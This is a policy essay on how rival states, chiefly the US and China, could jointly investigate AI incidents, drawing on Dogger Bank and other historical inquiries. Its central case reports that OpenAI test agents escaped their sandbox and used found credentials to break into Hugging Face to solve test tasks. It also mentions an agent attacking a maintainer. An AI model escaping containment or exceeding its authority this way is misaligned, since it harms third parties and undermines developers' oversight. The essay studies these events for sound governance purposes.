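# Joint fact-finding protocols for AI incidents between rival states

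## What a joint fact-finding protocol would settle

A joint fact-finding protocol is an agreement between two governments, made before an incident occurs, on how they will investigate it together. An AI protocol would cover accidents and intrusions in which an AI system in one country harms or threatens another. It would settle which records each side hands over, who examines them, by what deadline, and what happens if one side refuses. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have published no such agreement. In September 2026 they promised something more limited, a line for telling each other about incidents.

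An incident from July 2026 shows what the larger agreement would be for, although it involved no rival government. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, that is, as programs that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. The agents exploited software flaws to leave their closed test environment and then used login credentials they had found online to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended any of this. According to OpenAI, whose technical report reconstructs the episode, the agents were trying to solve the test tasks. The dates run as follows:

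- 8 July: the agents reach the public internet.
- 11 to 13 July: they compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an intrusion.
- 19 July: OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI makes this public.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, but suppose Hugging Face had been Chinese. By 16 July Beijing would have known about a skilled intrusion but not who was behind it. If Chinese officials had asked Washington about it on the 17th, Washington might have asked OpenAI, which could have replied in good faith that it knew of nothing, because it did not detect the activity until two days later. On the 21st, OpenAI would have announced that the intruder was its own software. Its honest denial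 would then have looked like a lie, and its explanation, that the agents broke in on their own to do better on a test, would have sounded much like a cover story to a suspicious intelligence service.

Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research environment, and the on-call staff advised that the test run need not stop. Within a busy company this looks like an ordinary misjudgement, but Beijing would see it as proof that somebody knew. The records that could show which reading is right, above all the record of what OpenAI's staff told the agents to do, are on the servers of the company under suspicion.

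A case from the spring of 2026 came closer to a real confrontation. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report about an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command. The analyst used an AI chatbot to process information on a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear-weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was wrong. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter, so the details call for some caution. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have seen an armed seizure, and the US military would have held the evidence that a chatbot's error had led to it.

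Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that governments that distrust each other may have little time and little information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. She warns that an accident could therefore set off retaliation.

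### Fact-finding and its neighbours

Joint fact-finding is an inquiry in which both parties to a dispute have agreed on the questions, evidence and investigators. Here the dispute is over an AI incident, meaning an event in which the malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes or could cause serious harm. The requesting state asks for evidence that the responding state holds. A country can be both at once. In the altered July case, China would want OpenAI's records, and the Americans would want the victim's because the victim's servers show what the intruders touched.

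Joint fact-finding is easy to confuse with other ways governments deal with a suspicious event, such as notification. A notification channel is an agreed line for telling the other government that an incident has happened, and it carries no duty to investigate. Even a perfect channel would have helped little between 16 and 20 July, because the side that had the explanation did not yet realize it.

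A fact-finding inquiry starts after an incident. Inspectors, by contrast, may come when nothing has gone wrong, to check whether a state is keeping a standing obligation such as a limit on weapons. Because an inquiry requires no prior promise of limits, two countries that don't intend to limit their AI development should find it easier to accept than inspection.

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out or ordered an act, as distinct from what technically happened. "An agent in this data centre sent these commands after receiving this instruction" is a technical finding, while "The American government attacked us" is an attribution. The two can overlap. If OpenAI's records had contained an instruction to break into Hugging Face, with the name of the person who typed it, the technical finding would have largely established who ordered the break-in. Whether a state is legally responsible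 for what a private company's software did is a separate question of international law, which engineers cannot answer from server records.

### The evidence in plain words

Most of what investigators would have wanted in July is in the logs, which are time-stamped records of what a system received, produced and did. An AI agent's logs include its tool use and its written reasoning, the notes that many current models produce as they work. A note in which an agent writes that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to its test is better evidence of an accident than a ministry's assurance.

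The company under suspicion keeps the logs and could alter them. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file, helps with part of this problem. It changes if the file changes, and it does not reveal the file's contents. A company could hand over the hash on the first day, even if lawyers spent a month arguing about the file. When the file arrived, anyone could check that it was the same one, but the hash would not reveal edits the company made before computing it. A chain of custody, a record of who held a piece of evidence at each moment, gives similar protection as the file changes hands. Compute records come from the data centre and show which chips ran which jobs, when, and for which customer, so they could expose a run left out of the logs.

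Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, so a request for the weights of a system that can break into computers is a request for both a trade secret and a weapon. Investigators may still want somebody to run the model, because a replay, running the same model again under reconstructed conditions, can show whether it repeats the behaviour. Replay does not require the requesting state to take a copy home. How close its experts get to the system is a separate question, and there are three usual levels:

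- Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only. An investigator types requests and reads the replies.
- Grey-box access lies between the other two. An investigator can query the model and also gets limited access to its inner workings. In an incident inquiry the company could add the deployment records, meaning the logs of what the model did in use, without opening up everything else.
- White-box access covers the model's internals and its training history.

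How much access a requesting state needs depends on what it suspects. Black-box tests on OpenAI's prototype could have shown that it was capable of such an intrusion, but nobody would have doubted that by then. The deployment records would show whether a person ordered it. If Beijing suspected that somebody had trained the model to attack Chinese systems without being told to, only white-box access would be enough, and that is the hardest kind to agree on politically. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. They think the United States is reluctant too, because it hosts so many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to. OpenAI did work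 with two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an assessment of its agents' behaviour, but neither acts for a rival state.

Two more terms concern bargaining over evidence. An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld evidence it could have produced. Without an agreed rule about such inferences, the other side can interpret a refusal however it likes. Linkage means making cooperation on one matter depend on concessions or conduct in another, such as releasing logs only after a tariff cut.

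### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that this channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described an exchange in that round of trade talks as the two sides' first AI dialogue. That description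 explains why both governments then spoke of a "next" one.

Agreement came within the week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The American text is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council confirmed the agreement a day later. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both wordings:

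| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

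"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference in wording may be a matter of taste. But if American officials came to read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems, the two governments might disagree about whether the channel covers a chatbot that misjudges a ship's cargo.

One sentence about a channel leaves nearly everything open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Huxiu's commentator adds that Beijing has not clearly named an office to take the calls, and that the two sides have not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. He says China does not want one side alone to have the power to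 define such a threat.

Some Chinese commentary calls for much more than a telephone line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The post calls for the November talks to settle which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if they fail to comply. A rule about what to share would be the start of an evidence protocol. Neither government has adopted the post's list.

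It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. On 10 November Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the countries were setting up the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described it as a plan. A week later the governments had announced no date for the exchange. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That account mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports agreement on minimum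 guardrails for AI safety, but what those guardrails are has not been published so far. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month.

As of early December 2026, both governments have promised a channel, but neither has published a procedure for using it or any requirement to produce evidence.

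### The nearest proposals

Researchers have gone further than the governments. The most developed proposal is Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It proposes a standing body that would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying incidents, and hold consultation and review after an incident. A coordinating group would sit above subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two governments would build the body in phases. The format adapts a US-China agreement on military safety at sea.

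Post-incident review comes closer to joint fact-finding than anything else in these schemes. Participants have to bring some facts, and a subgroup with industry members would include people who know where the logs are. But the review function Godek and Elmgren list does not require anyone to bring specific evidence, so each government could present its own summary and leave with that account unchanged. To turn review into an evidence protocol, the parties would have to specify which records to provide, the level of access, a deadline and how to choose the investigators.

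*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier and deliberately more modest IAPS proposal by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, calls for a dedicated line between civilian agencies. It suggests that the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the government's main point of contact with AI developers) represent the United States, and that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration (the lead AI regulator) represent China. It objects to existing lines on both practical and political grounds. The defence telephone link between the two countries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call and has no AI specialists at either end. China also did not answer American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

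The channel that Elmgren and Koh describe would be voluntary and would carry technical facts about incidents. They exclude attribution and intelligence sharing, and clearly adversarial incidents that have been attributed to a state would be handled elsewhere. These limits are sensible for a channel that has to survive political tension, but they leave a gap in the case that matters most here, an incident that could be either a malfunction or an attack. Between 16 and 20 July, nobody outside the test environment could have said which of these the Hugging Face intrusion was. Once a government had decided that it was an attack, the incident would leave the channel, and the decision would rest on whatever evidence that government happened to have. Elmgren and Koh also define an incident narrowly, as one that poses a danger to life or property requiring an urgent, large-scale response, and the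 July intrusion might not have met that definition.

Xiao would start even more modestly, with designated AI emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, which could grow into fuller crisis communication as trust develops. She also suggests a joint technical working group that would meet regularly on subjects such as testing and incident reporting. These proposals offer little as procedures for handling evidence, but her diagnosis is more useful. She describes an "expertise-authority gap": companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments hold the authority to manage a crisis. A contact point in a ministry would reach the authority but not necessarily the expertise. In July the answer was in a company's test logs, and the company's own staff took until 20 July to find it. A protocol that bound only ministries would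 need a way to get such logs quickly.

### Before a crisis or after one

The argument for settling all this early is partly about cost. Elmgren and Koh call a voluntary channel one of the cheapest instruments available to either government, and they think waiting for mature incident reporting at home would take too long. They doubt that China would demand concessions for taking part, because neither side has much reason to use its participation as leverage while both expect to benefit about equally. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a related case for establishing a habit of talking before anyone needs it.

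The argument for agreeing on rules before an incident is stronger for fact-finding than for notification. Before an incident, neither government knows whether it will be requesting logs or holding them, so each has some reason to want rules it could accept in either position. Once an incident has happened, the state holding the logs judges every clause by what it would reveal about that incident, and a proposal to share records sounds like an accusation.

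Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that this kind of foresight will achieve much, since in their reading of history it has rarely produced durable regimes on its own. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new rules for banks. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would veto them. Because the United States and China both put national advantage first, Wilkinson and colleagues expect that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore.

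This is a serious objection, and the events of 2026 give it some support. The July intrusion and the reported near-boarding of the cargo ship both preceded the September agreement. Huxiu's commentator notes that CNN published on 18 September, the talks began on the 20th and the text appeared on the 26th, though he concedes that neither government has connected these events. Trump and Xi had also agreed on a dialogue in May, before the July intrusion and before anyone had reported on the ship. If the scares did help, they produced one sentence about a channel.

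The historical cases are a better guide to AI governance in general than to a disputed AI incident. After Chernobyl, other governments did not need to work out whether the Soviet Union had attacked them. The WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, another of the Chatham House examples, are a closer match because Washington and London blamed North Korea. Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with stronger national cyber authorities and clearer norms of state behaviour. These are useful steps that countries take on their own side of a dispute, so they give little reason to expect that a crisis with a suspected culprit will by itself produce a joint inquiry.

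The Chatham House paper finds that governments respond best to a crisis when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, and it recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks and modular agreements that states can adopt quickly. A fact-finding protocol suits that approach because officials could draft most of it, and even rehearse it on an invented incident, without releasing any real files. Governments may well refuse access to model weights until a disaster changes what they will tolerate, but they need to agree on record-keeping before an incident, because a later agreement cannot recover logs that a company has already deleted.

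## Which incidents start an inquiry, and what it may ask

Even a company that has kept all its logs has no reason to open them to investigators until both governments accept that an inquiry has begun. A protocol therefore needs a trigger (the condition that opens an inquiry) and a mandate (the questions investigators may answer). The September agreement contains neither. The closest thing to a trigger is in the American proposal from a few days earlier, which covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Each government would interpret that phrase for itself, and would probably apply it more broadly to the other side's accidents than to its own.

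### The trigger

One option is to start an inquiry only when harm passes a set threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt in one incident, or property losses above $1 billion. A threshold like this keeps out trivial complaints, but harm often appears late and far from its cause. A developer can detect the theft of its model weights but can't see how the thieves use them, and the people eventually harmed can't trace the damage back to the theft. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detection asymmetry". A high threshold would also have missed the July intrusion, because it killed nobody.

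A list of incident types avoids the need to prove harm. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, governments must report any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new human influenza, however mild. An AI list could include stolen weights and agents that have escaped their developer's control. IAPS has moved some way in this direction since September. Its memo *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification* recommends a standard text template for serious incidents and gives examples of when to activate the channel. But only the state holding the evidence may know that a listed incident has happened. In the altered July case, Beijing would have seen a break-in and had no way to tell that an escaped agent was behind it.

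The remaining option is to give each government the right to open an inquiry by requesting one, without first proving what kind of incident occurred. This suits the victim of an unexplained intrusion, but a government could abuse it by filing a request after every ordinary breach in the hope of learning about its rival's laboratories. A sensible safeguard would be to require the requesting state to share its evidence first, such as the network addresses, times and commands that the victim's servers recorded. An annual cap on requests would also help. The voluntary channel that Elmgren and Koh propose does not include this right.

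A protocol could use all of these for different purposes. The list would oblige the state with the evidence to report an incident, and the right to ask would protect a state that can see only the damage. The amount of harm seems more useful for deciding how much evidence the responding state must produce than whether to hold an inquiry.

### Eight criteria, tried on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed attempt so far to define a trigger, though they wrote it for international coordination in general, not for rivals. They started with 27 candidate factors and settled on eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order. The assessment leads to escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which passes on a warning or offers of help; or no action.

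1. Was AI a cause? The assessor drops the incident only with reasonable confidence that it was not. A doubtful case stays in while somebody gathers more evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws leave out military and national-security uses.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? There are three: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; somebody has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any of these means escalation without proof of harm.
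4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If others share its root cause, the assessor adds up the harm of the whole cluster. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a shared pattern of use and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. How bad is the harm? The assessor looks for harm in ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and rates it on a five-level scale. Either of the top two levels means escalation.
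6. Is it crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two countries is enough for escalation. So is harm that is still spreading across a border, if it is irreversible or if another country has to act to contain it.
7. Is any of the damage permanent? Permanent damage in one country means escalation if it has consequences for others, even when the incident itself is over.
8. Was it a near miss? The result is an alert if the averted harm would have reached the top two levels and the same failure could occur in other developers' systems or other countries.

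The researchers then ran ten documented incidents through these steps. Five escalated: a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding agent, sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two produced alerts: a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed, and an agent that had publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its code. Three led to no action: an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed role for AI, the Israeli military's AI targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

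The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a traceable AI role, and worked badly on harm that builds up over many small interactions. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the top two severity levels in any category, and both escalated because they crossed borders. Elsewhere the paper says the severity step caught the deepfakes, so the scoring is not entirely consistent. Ten incidents is a small sample, and the people who designed the test also applied it. They accept that other assessors might have judged differently.

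The military case matters more for Washington and Beijing. The paper proposes no excluded domains, yet its test applies a military exclusion to the Israeli targeting systems, which would have been the most severe of the ten incidents. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account by Gomez and Machado, also gives military use as an example of what the scope check filters out. The chatbot error about the Chinese cargo ship would probably have reached the last step and produced an alert, but a military exclusion would have removed it at the second step. A US-China protocol that excluded military systems would therefore not cover that error, which is the closest the two countries are reported to have come to an armed confrontation over an AI mistake.

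The altered July case shows another limit of criteria like these, which is that they can sort incidents only once somebody has the facts. On 16 July an official in Beijing could have kept the incident under consideration at the first step without knowing whether AI was involved. At the third step the official would have had to say whether the developer still controlled its system, when even OpenAI did not yet know that it had a problem. The same problem arose in the ten trials, where the gap that Gomez and colleagues met most consistently was in data that AI developers hold. They think developers are unlikely to share this data without a legal obligation. A state that lacks the facts therefore needs a right to ask for them.

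Gomez and colleagues also considered making intent a criterion but rejected the idea. Assessors can rarely establish intent early on, and the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Three of the five incidents that escalated had a state or a state-linked group behind them, so excluding hostile acts would have removed most of the serious cases.

### What investigators may ask

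"What happened?" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

| Question | In the July intrusion | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Logs from both companies |
| Why did it do it? | To solve the test tasks, according to OpenAI | The agents' instructions and written reasoning, perhaps a replay |
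| Who directed it? | OpenAI staff ran the test; the company says it did not intend the break-in | Account records, internal messages, possibly intelligence |
| Who is responsible? | A matter of law and politics | Legal argument about duties and control |

Engineers from two hostile countries could plausibly agree on what an AI system did, and perhaps on why. Establishing who directed it is harder, because investigators may need to read a company's or a ministry's private messages, and the answer may amount to accusing a government. The two states can still dispute responsibility after accepting all the facts, because a state may owe something for harm it neither ordered nor knew about.

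Elmgren and Koh avoid the most dangerous cases by leaving attribution, and attacks already blamed on a state, to other mechanisms. The history of US-China communication supports this choice. China left the defence telephone link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023, and it cancelled several military dialogues over the Pelosi visit. A line that carried accusations would probably go unused too. Accusations of hacking also often rest on intelligence, and a government defending one before a joint inquiry may have to reveal how it got that intelligence.

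Excluding alleged attacks seems right for a notification line, but it takes away much of the point of an inquiry. If both governments already accept that a system malfunctioned, a decent company report may be all they need. The cases where shared facts could prevent retaliation are those where one side suspects an attack. The exclusion would also let a minister who dislikes where an inquiry is heading end it by publicly blaming the other state. The protocol could partly fix this by requiring an inquiry, once open, to continue whatever either government says about who was responsible.

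A compromise is to allow inquiries into disputed incidents but let the investigators report only on what the system did and why. In the July case, this would have established nearly everything Beijing needed to know. It would establish much less about the espionage campaign, because investigators could report that operators had told the model to break into certain networks but not who the operators were, which is the point the two governments dispute. Still, an agreed record of the instructions would prevent anyone from later passing the campaign off as a malfunction.

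A typed order to break in, though, would be evidence of both why the break-in happened and who was responsible. The mandate could let investigators publish the order, when it was sent and the account that sent it, but not who was behind the account or on whose authority they acted. Governments would then draw their own conclusions from the same record.

A guilty state could also exploit a narrow mandate. It could run an attack through an AI agent and prepare the logs to look like a test gone wrong. A joint report that "the system acted without instruction" would then wrongly clear it. Investigators would have to be free to write that they found no instruction in the records they saw, and that those records could not rule one out.

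### The Dogger Bank inquiry

The best-known joint inquiry between hostile powers examined who was to blame as well as what happened, and it succeeded. In October 1904, Russia was at war with Japan and sending its Baltic fleet to the Far East. Russian agents had warned of Japanese torpedo boats in European waters, and the fleet's commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, could not check the warnings. The inquiry's report, which the U.S. Department of State's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905) reproduces in English, describes what followed.

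On the evening of 21 October the transport ship Kamchatka, which had fallen behind with engine damage, fired on a Swedish vessel and some others. At 8.45 its captain radioed that torpedo boats were attacking him from all sides. Rozhestvensky worked out that these boats could reach his division at about one in the morning, and at ten he ordered his ships to keep a closer watch.

At about one o'clock the division came upon some thirty trawlers from Hull, fishing near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. A green rocket, a routine signal telling the trawlers which way to fish, put the Russian officers on their guard. Lookouts then spotted a vessel without lights roughly two nautical miles away and took it for a torpedo boat, and Admiral Rozhestvensky gave the order to fire. Moments later a searchlight picked out an obvious trawler. He signalled his ships to spare the trawlers, but his lookouts had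 meanwhile seen a second suspicious shape on the other side, and the firing went on for ten to twelve minutes. It killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one boat and damaged five. Shells also hit the Russian cruiser Aurora. Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers earlier, turned a searchlight on them, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

Britain was Japan's ally, and the British public was furious. France suggested a commission of inquiry, a procedure created by the Hague peace conference of 1899, and on 25 November Britain and Russia signed an agreement to set one up. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* records that the commission's mandate was to investigate the disputed facts and determine responsibility and the degree of blame. The mandate covered subjects of other countries, so the commission could consider the Russian theory that Japanese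 boats had been there. The five commissioners were Admirals Beaumont of Britain, Dubasov of Russia, Davis of the United States, Fournier of France and Spaun of Austria-Hungary.

At the close of the hearings, Russia's agents still argued that the circumstances justified a commander in firing and that neither Rozhestvensky nor his subordinates were responsible, according to a cable from Paris in *North Sea Commission*, from the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The commissioners reported on 26 February 1905, three months after the agreement. A majority found that no torpedo boats had been nearby, that opening fire was not justifiable, and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. Dubasov dissented and maintained that suspicious vessels had provoked the fire. All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile and that Rozhestvensky had tried throughout to protect boats he recognised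 as trawlers. The commissioners wrote that they lacked the information to decide why the firing to port had continued.

The commissioners ended by declaring that their findings did not discredit the military qualities or the humanity of the admiral or his men. This seems at odds with their finding that he had fired on fishermen without justification, but it made the report easier for Russia to accept. Russia accepted the decision and paid Britain about $300,000. In London, The Spectator (1905) wrote that the conclusion "completely meets the justice of the case".

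An inquiry can therefore succeed even when its mandate includes blame, but Dogger Bank was an easier case than many AI incidents would be. Nobody doubted that Russian ships had fired, and the dispute was over why. The blame fell on an officer who had made a mistake at night, so Russia could pay compensation without admitting that its government had ordered an attack on British civilians. Russia was also already fighting one war and had reason to avoid another. An AI inquiry that asked who had directed an agent might name an intelligence service, and gentle wording at the end of the report would not make that finding acceptable.

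### The Hague rules

The 1899 convention recommended commissions for differences of opinion on points of fact, in disputes involving "neither honour nor vital interests". Britain and Russia went further when they asked a commission to decide who was to blame after warships fired on civilians.

When governments revised the convention in 1907, they added detailed rules of procedure and kept both limits. Article 9 repeats the exception for honour and vital interests. Under Article 10, the parties define in a special agreement for each inquiry which facts the commission will examine and what powers it has. Under Article 23, they promise to supply the commission with what it needs "as fully as they may think possible". Under Article 35, the commission's report contains findings of fact but does not have the force of an arbitration award, and the parties are free to decide what to do about it.

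Limiting the report to facts is worth copying. In the *Tubantia* case, a commission investigating the 1916 sinking of a Dutch liner concluded that a German submarine had torpedoed it, but left open whether the commander had done so knowingly. Germany had denied involvement, so even that limited finding settled a disputed fact.

The Hague exception for honour and vital interests would suit AI incidents poorly. Each state judges its own honour and interests, so any state could use the exception to avoid an inquiry. An AI model that can break into foreign networks affects vital interests almost by definition. It would be better to protect specific secrets, such as model weights, than to exempt whole disputes. The Hague system also required states to negotiate a new agreement after every incident, when agreement was hardest to reach. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists only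 five reports between 1905 and 1962, all about ships.

### Three offers refused

More recently, governments have proposed joint inquiries after an incident and been refused. The reasons for refusal in three cases differ enough to show what an agreement made beforehand might have changed.

In November 2014 hackers crippled the computers of Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong Un. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government, citing similarities to earlier North Korean malware and overlaps in network infrastructure. It said it could not share everything because it had to protect sensitive sources. The next day North Korea denied involvement, proposed a joint investigation and threatened serious consequences if Washington refused. The White House stood by the FBI's conclusion and replied that if North Korea wanted to help, it could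 admit guilt and compensate Sony.

A protocol could have removed some of the American objections by starting the inquiry before the FBI named a culprit and by separating the malware and server records from the secret intelligence. But the United States already believed it knew who was responsible, and no procedure for handling evidence would have changed that. It saw the offer as a suspect's request to inspect the case against him. North Korea may also have made the offer because it expected a refusal, which required nothing of it. Under a standing protocol, it would have had to produce its own records.

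The Salisbury poisoning shows that a treaty may not get rival states to investigate an incident together. On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Theresa May, the British prime minister, told Parliament on 12 March that either the Russian state had done it or Russia had lost control of the substance, and she gave Moscow until the end of the next day to explain. Governments may well have to decide between the same two explanations, an attack or a loss of control, after an AI incident. Russia denied involvement, asked for samples and a joint investigation, and said that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave it ten days to reply. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats and called the proposed joint inquiry perverse because it considered Russia the likely perpetrator. On 4 April the executive council of the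 Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) rejected Russia's proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

Here the two states already had a treaty, with rules for requesting clarification and a technical body to call on, but they argued about which rules applied. A more exact agreement might have settled whether Russia had one day or ten to respond, and who received samples. It could hardly have persuaded Britain to investigate alongside the government it suspected. Asking outsiders a narrow technical question did work. At Britain's request, the OPCW analysed samples and confirmed the British identification of the chemical, without saying where it came from or who had used it. This was close to an inquiry limited to what happened, and Russia still rejected the British accusation.

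The 2022 missile incident is the most promising case for a prior agreement. On 9 March an unarmed Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. India stayed silent for two days, then said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing, and ordered an internal inquiry. Pakistan said this was not enough and demanded a joint inquiry, but India never agreed. In August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, though it had first blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan rejected the outcome and repeated its demand.

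India gave no detailed public reason for refusing. It had an obvious interest in hiding how it stores and launches missiles, and an internal inquiry let it decide what to reveal. A 1991 agreement between the two countries required prompt investigation of accidental airspace violations and a report to the other side's air force. But its drafters had aircraft in mind, and it left the investigation to the side at fault.

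India had admitted the missile was its own and Pakistan had not retaliated, so neither had to concede guilt before discussing the facts. An agreement made beforehand could have required immediate notice and settled which launch records Pakistani experts could see and which details of the missile India could withhold. The questions Pakistan published that March could have formed most of the inquiry's mandate. Pakistan asked what path the missile had taken, why it had not destroyed itself, whether India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance, and why nobody had called.

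## Preserving and handing over logs, model versions and compute records

Some of the evidence will disappear before two governments agree that an inquiry is open, so the duty to preserve it should begin as soon as a notification or request arrives. States should find this duty easy to accept, since nothing has to leave the country. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a tentative proposal on a personal blog, suggests that in the first six hours the company should secure its logs, note which model versions were involved and restrict access, before it tries to explain what happened. The company can reach the evidence fastest, but commercial and political pressure to settle on a coherent story may lead its staff to overlook files that don't fit.

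### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect evidence in an "order of volatility", starting with whatever will vanish soonest. They copy a computer's memory before its disks, and its disks before its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a similar order for AI systems. It has nine layers, from the most fleeting to the most stable:

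1. Chip memory: the numbers a processor holds while the model is working. The next request may overwrite them.
2. The context window: all the text in front of the model at a given step, including its instructions and any documents it has retrieved. It usually goes when the request ends, unless the company saves it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which investigators can recover only if somebody was already capturing them.
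4. The memory of the host computer, including the state of the software that runs the agent.
5. Serving logs: requests, responses and the system's decisions about where to send them.
6. Retrieval stores: the document collections a model searches. They survive, but they change whenever somebody adds or removes a document.
7. Saved traces of an agent's actions, and the agent's own stored memory.
8. Model weights, including copies saved during training.
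9. Training data and the records of how the developer used it.

An order to preserve evidence will usually come too late for the first four layers. A protocol can protect the context window only by requiring companies to record it routinely, at least for agents that can reach outside systems. When an agent's history outgrows its context window during a long task, the software replaces the history with a summary, and the model works from that summary. If the log held only the original messages, investigators would have to guess what was in the context window when the model acted.

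Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the fleeting evidence on the list exists only if somebody switched on recording beforehand. They add that the stable evidence, which can often explain the most, usually stays with the developer, so the victim has the least access to the evidence it most needs.

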